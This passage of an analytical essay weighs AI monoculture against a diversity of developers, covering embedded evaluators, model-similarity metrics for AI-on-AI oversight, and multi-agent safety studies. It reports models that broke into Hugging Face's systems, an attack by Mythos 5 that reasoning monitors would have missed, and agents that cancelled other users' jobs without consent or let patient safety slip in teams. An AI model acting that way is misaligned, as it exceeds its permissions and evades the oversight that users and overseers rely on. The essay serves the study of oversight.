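Shared flaws can also get worse if models train on each other's output. In experiments with small language models, Hodel and West found that four models did better than one over ten rounds of retraining. Their explanation is that a model trained only on its own output can't recover information it has lost. Several different models may each retain something the others have lost, so training on their combined output can restore it.

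The group of 16 models started badly because each had only a sixteenth of the data, but improved over time. When Hodel and West extended one experiment to 20 rounds, the best number of models kept rising. Replacing 10% of the model-written text with real text in each round slowed the decline, but diversity had a larger effect.

The experiments measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia text, which is very different from measuring their goals. But if alignment flaws spread through training data in a similar way, a single lineage of models could look best in early tests and do worse after several generations.

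Variety also helps people learn which methods work, and Hedden and Raghavan consider the loss of this benefit perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They simulated 1,000 people who each chose whichever of two options had the better record so far. If the better option had bad luck early on, people abandoned it and never learned that it was better. Dividing the people into groups that could not see each other's results made this less likely, because the same bad luck rarely affected every group. Similarly, if every AI developer adopted the alignment method that looked best in 2026, nobody would discover that a neglected method worked better on more capable models.

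### The case for one excellent system

Hedden and Raghavan nevertheless reject a common complaint about monoculture, that an applicant whom a shared algorithm scores poorly won't find work anywhere. They reply that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one however many algorithms the employers use. If each firm has one job and uses an algorithm that ranks a different applicant first, someone whom every algorithm ranks second can be left without work.

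This is a strong reply about hiring, but it doesn't apply to alignment, because no rule fixes the number of AI systems that fail. In the five-system example, the average number of failures stays at 0.5, but a shared cause makes it much more likely that all five fail.

Another of their arguments, more relevant to safety, is that a single system can combine the judgments of many, forming what is called an ensemble. In simulations with 1,000 applicants, firms that all used the average of many algorithms' scores hired the best people. Firms with separate algorithms came a close second, and firms that shared one ordinary algorithm were further behind. However, the simulations assumed that the algorithms made independent errors, and real models often don't. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that ensembles would always be practical, since somebody has to pay for all the component algorithms.

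They also point out that problems may be easier to find and fix when one algorithm makes all the decisions. The same is true of AI models. If everyone used one system, researchers could concentrate on testing it, and a correction would reach every user at once. (So would a faulty update, as CrowdStrike's customers discovered.)

One excellent system can be safer than several worse ones. Suppose a single system has a 1% chance of an alignment failure. The alternative is five systems that each have a 10% chance of failure, with a 30% chance that they succeed or fail together rather than independently. All five would fail 3% of the time, and at least one would fail 32% of the time, so the single system is better on both counts. If the chance of a shared outcome were only 5%, all five would fail 0.5% of the time, and the single system would be more likely to leave nobody with a working AI.

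It is hard to verify that a system's chance of failure is 1% rather than 10%. Anthropic says its tests before release did not reveal that its models were capable of misalignment as severe as in the 2026 incidents. If people relied on a single system and had overestimated its safety to the same degree, they would have no other system of similar ability to turn to.

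## What few or many systems mean for oversight

Tests before release can miss serious flaws, so people also need ways to inspect AI developers, catch their models' mistakes and stop using a model that goes wrong. The number of developers matters most to human inspectors. When one AI model checks another, the check's usefulness depends on how differently the two behave.

### Inspecting five companies or twenty

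Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, much the same access as its own employees (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six members (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Placing a team of that size at each of five frontier developers would take 30 people. Covering all 21 companies whose models Chen tested would take 126, and there may not be that many qualified people.

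Large developers can also afford more safety work. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in independent evaluation (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). For Anthropic, that averages at least $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its revenue at its third-quarter pace. MiniMax spent less than $200 million on all its research computing in a year.

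But a very large developer is hard to discipline. In June 2026 a US order took one Claude model off the market for less than three weeks. A long ban on every Claude model would disrupt far more customers, given Anthropic's large share of business spending. Large developers also help to set the terms of their own inspection. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes seven principles that OpenAI wants assessors to follow, including a reasonable request for time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings.

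Having several developers lets inspectors compare them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI zero for explaining how it acquires training data, and that score is more useful when readers can see how other companies did. Customers can also leave a developer they distrust. But leaving doesn't undo a disaster, and the more developers there are, the greater the chance that at least one is careless.

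### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Rivalry helped bring evaluators into AI companies. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised them "employee-like access". In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

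Evaluators have reason to work inside a company because some dangers arise long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff get six weeks with a handful of models, may not publish results about internal-only ones, and do not have access comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are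 no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

One advantage of having more than one developer is that these critics could compare OpenAI's arrangement with Anthropic's. But competition also gives companies a reason for secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

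METR could still publish its main conclusions, some of them unwelcome, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR now works with both companies, which makes them easier to compare. But one weakness in METR's methods could leave the same gap in oversight at both, much as Irregular's mistake affected several developers' tests.

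### Models that nobody can recall

Outsiders can test an open-weight model without asking permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists reviews of DeepSeek and Qwen models done without the Chinese developers, whereas its reviews of American companies' models were done in partnership with those companies. However, a model's parameters do not show what happened during training or how the developer uses more capable models internally.

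Rules on open-weight models work best when they apply before release. A government can order a company to switch off a closed model, but it cannot delete every copy of a model that people have downloaded. Users can also retrain their copies to remove safeguards. The United States could forbid cloud companies from hosting a particular Chinese model, which would probably stop most businesses from using it, but not someone with their own chips. American rules on developers would also not cover most of the US market for open models, because the leading open models are Chinese.

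The permanence of open weights also protects customers. A supplier that raises prices or gives in to political pressure can't take back a model that its customers already run themselves. Customers can therefore leave a supplier more easily, but a dangerous model is also harder to stop.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

A single dominant developer could slow its work whenever it judged the risks too high. A developer with close rivals may lose customers if it slows alone, so it has a reason to seek an agreement with them to slow together, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

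This conflict reached court in September 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, alleging an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering safety discussions, while OpenAI's Sam Altman saw no need to wait for one. President Trump rejected calls for regulation.

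The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that competition encourages responsibility and that private agreements would replace each company's accountability. But senior staff at several leading developers had signed a statement in July describing "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. If the staff are right, no company will slow down alone for long.

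An agreement among four American companies would also leave out Chinese developers. The best open-weight model was about three months behind the leaders in early December, so a complete pause longer than that could put a company outside the agreement in front. (It might take longer in practice, because followers learn partly by copying the leaders.)

### When one model checks another

People can't read everything AI models produce, so developers use other models to grade answers, label training data and watch for bad behaviour. Suppose a model writes a dangerous flaw into one program in 100, and a second model misses 10% of these flaws. If the misses are unrelated to the cause of the flaw, one program in 1,000 gets through with the flaw. If half the flaws come from blind spots that both models share, the second model misses all of those and 10% of the rest, and 5.5 programs in 1,000 get through.

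Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how similarity between models affects this kind of oversight. They devised a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which uses the probabilities that models give to each option in multiple-choice questions. For questions with m options, it is:

CAPA = (A − E) / (1 − E)

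E = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1)

A is the observed agreement, the average chance that the two models pick the same option if each picks according to its probabilities. E is the agreement expected from independent models, where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities the two models give to the correct answer. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and the maximum is 1.

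If two models each give the correct answer an average probability of 80% on four-option questions, the agreement expected by chance, E, is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If they actually agree 80% of the time, CAPA is about 0.42. An older measure counted two models as agreeing whenever both were wrong, but CAPA counts wrong answers as agreement only when they are the same.

**Judges prefer models like themselves.** Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether 39 models had answered 8,707 questions correctly, without showing the judges the right answers. One judge, among Alibaba's larger Qwen models, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge reversed the two models' ranking.

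The bias extended to models from other companies. A judge's scores correlated with its similarity to the models it judged, at 0.84 on average. Part of this correlation arose because better models resemble the judges more and deserve higher scores. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65 and still statistically significant for every judge. Choosing a judge from another company therefore does not guarantee a fair judgment.

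**Models learn more from teachers that are less like them.** In another experiment, larger models trained on labels from small models that had already learned the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their teachers' 79.2%. The gain was larger when teacher and student were less alike (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the gap in accuracy).

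Some of the improvement came from bringing out knowledge the student already had. To separate this from what the student learned from the teacher, the researchers also trained a version of each student on correct labels. On questions that this version got wrong but the teacher got right, the teacher-trained students were right 42.2% of the time. The teacher had evidently passed on knowledge that the student lacked, which a near-copy of the student could not have done.

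**Better models make more similar mistakes.** Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models on two sets of hard questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and used CAPA to measure similarity only between models from different developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. If the trend continues, AI oversight will become less independent as models become too capable for people to check.

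### How well the warning has held up

Kim and colleagues later found the same pattern in a larger collection of models. In the car-wash test of common sense, mostly the weaker models failed together, which is evidence against this pattern, but the test covered only 12 models.

The dispute over measuring likeness also affects CAPA, because its baseline treats all questions as equally hard. If two models each answer 90% of easy four-option questions and 30% of hard ones correctly, and their errors are otherwise independent, their CAPA is about 0.2 even though they share no flaw. Two models that guess at random would score 0 on the same questions. CAPA can therefore rise with ability even if models don't share more flaws. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which is evidence against difficulty as the main explanation, but they did not estimate each question's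 difficulty and adjust for it.

The results on judges and teachers are also correlations. To prove that similarity causes the problem, researchers would have to make a model less similar to another without making it worse, and they don't yet know how. The teachers and students were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions are a poor proxy for monitoring an agent that works for hours.

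Monitors that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed its attack, a realistic example of a checker repeating a model's mistake. This may be more because the monitors relied on the model's account of events than because the models were similar. A monitor that examined network traffic instead could have helped even if it ran on the same model.

### When nobody is responsible for the whole

Adding more agents can make oversight worse even when each behaves well alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient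 on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Meeting the 95% target meant catching at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

Teams of agents made less safe choices than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. How a model behaved when working alone, or in one kind of team, was therefore a poor guide to how it behaved in another kind of team.

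The main reason for the gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically explained 84% of the gap, but much less of the gap in the news task.

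Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did giving them a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change any agent's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

The agents in that experiment at least had a common goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user a separate agent and had the users compete for limited resources, such as computing time or clinic appointments. A single coordinating agent that served everyone did better than the separate agents in all four settings.

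In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget for running AI jobs overnight. With Claude Opus 5, a coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, while separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. Many agents in large teams never did anything. Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while agents running on Opus 5 never did.

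Users didn't have to give up their own agents to fix this. With a team lead that ranked jobs by value, the Claude teams outperformed the coordinator in groups of four and eight, but not in groups of sixteen. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for its coordinator. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork of limited agents could become generally capable. Such a patchwork would probably also need shared rules or someone responsible for the overall result.

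Variety among AI agents can solve some of the coordination problems that come from having many of them. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents running on the same model had to divide their requests so that the group could complete up to eight jobs. When all nine Gemini agents saw the same arbitrary number in their instructions, the group completed 5.5 jobs on average. When each saw a different number, it completed 7.25. Each option's overall share of requests hardly changed, so the benefit came from agents in the same group making different choices. Different numbers did not help Claude Haiku agents, because they all chose the same option anyway.

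### Measures that could change the outcome

Governments and large customers could try to influence the number of suppliers, the diversity of their models' behaviour, or both.

| Measure | Effect on the number of suppliers | Effect on diversity of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Merger control | Keeps existing rivals apart | Small, unless a merger would end a distinct lineage |
| Interoperability | Helps small rivals win customers | Uncertain |
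| Public computing power | Helps new developers, mostly behind the frontier | Large only if they train on different data |
| Requirements to use several suppliers | Guarantees business for a second supplier | Small, unless the rule measures behaviour |
| Tests for common flaws | None directly | Direct, if developers or customers act on the results |

**Merger control.** If two companies with market shares of a and b per cent merge, the HHI rises by 2ab. On Menlo's figures for API spending, a merger between Anthropic and Google would add 990 points and reduce the effective number of suppliers from 2.5 to 2.0. Authorities can block such a merger, but they can't make a struggling developer profitable, and a rival can hire most of that developer's staff without buying the company. Merger control could also stop developers from buying the independent evaluators that assess them. *OpenAI Somewhat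 Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

Common formats for requests, stored memories and agents' tools would let customers change models without rebuilding their software. The UK's cloud inquiry sought similar changes to make switching between cloud providers easier. With common formats, customers could replace an unsafe model quickly, or add a checker that behaves differently from their main model. But they could also all move more quickly to the same popular model.

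Governments could give researchers and small developers time on publicly owned chips. Matching the leading developers would cost tens of billions of dollars, but a smaller programme could support training on unusual data or independent safety research. If the recipients only adapted existing models such as Qwen or Kimi, the programme would not add new model lineages, even if the adapted models had new brand names.

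A government could require hospitals or banks to use at least two AI suppliers for critical work. That would help them through an outage or a price rise, but it would do less about shared mistakes. Chen found that models' errors are nearly as correlated between companies as within one. A better rule for checking work would set a maximum similarity between the two models, using CAPA or a measure that adjusts for difficulty. It would also set a minimum accuracy, because an inaccurate model can be very different from a good one.

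**Tests for shared flaws.** Most evaluations measure how often one model fails. To find flaws that models share, an evaluator would give many companies' models the same undisclosed tests and report which cases they all failed. METR's exercise with four developers shows that rivals will sometimes take part in a joint assessment. Developers could also publish each model's answer to every benchmark question instead of just its total score, as Goel and colleagues recommend, so that anyone could calculate how often models fail on the same questions.

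These tests would probably cost much less than creating another frontier developer, and without them nobody can tell whether the other measures have increased diversity. But if every developer trained its models to pass the same tests, the models could become more alike and keep whatever flaws the tests missed. Using several evaluators with separate, secret tests would reduce that risk, but it would require more specialists, who are already scarce.
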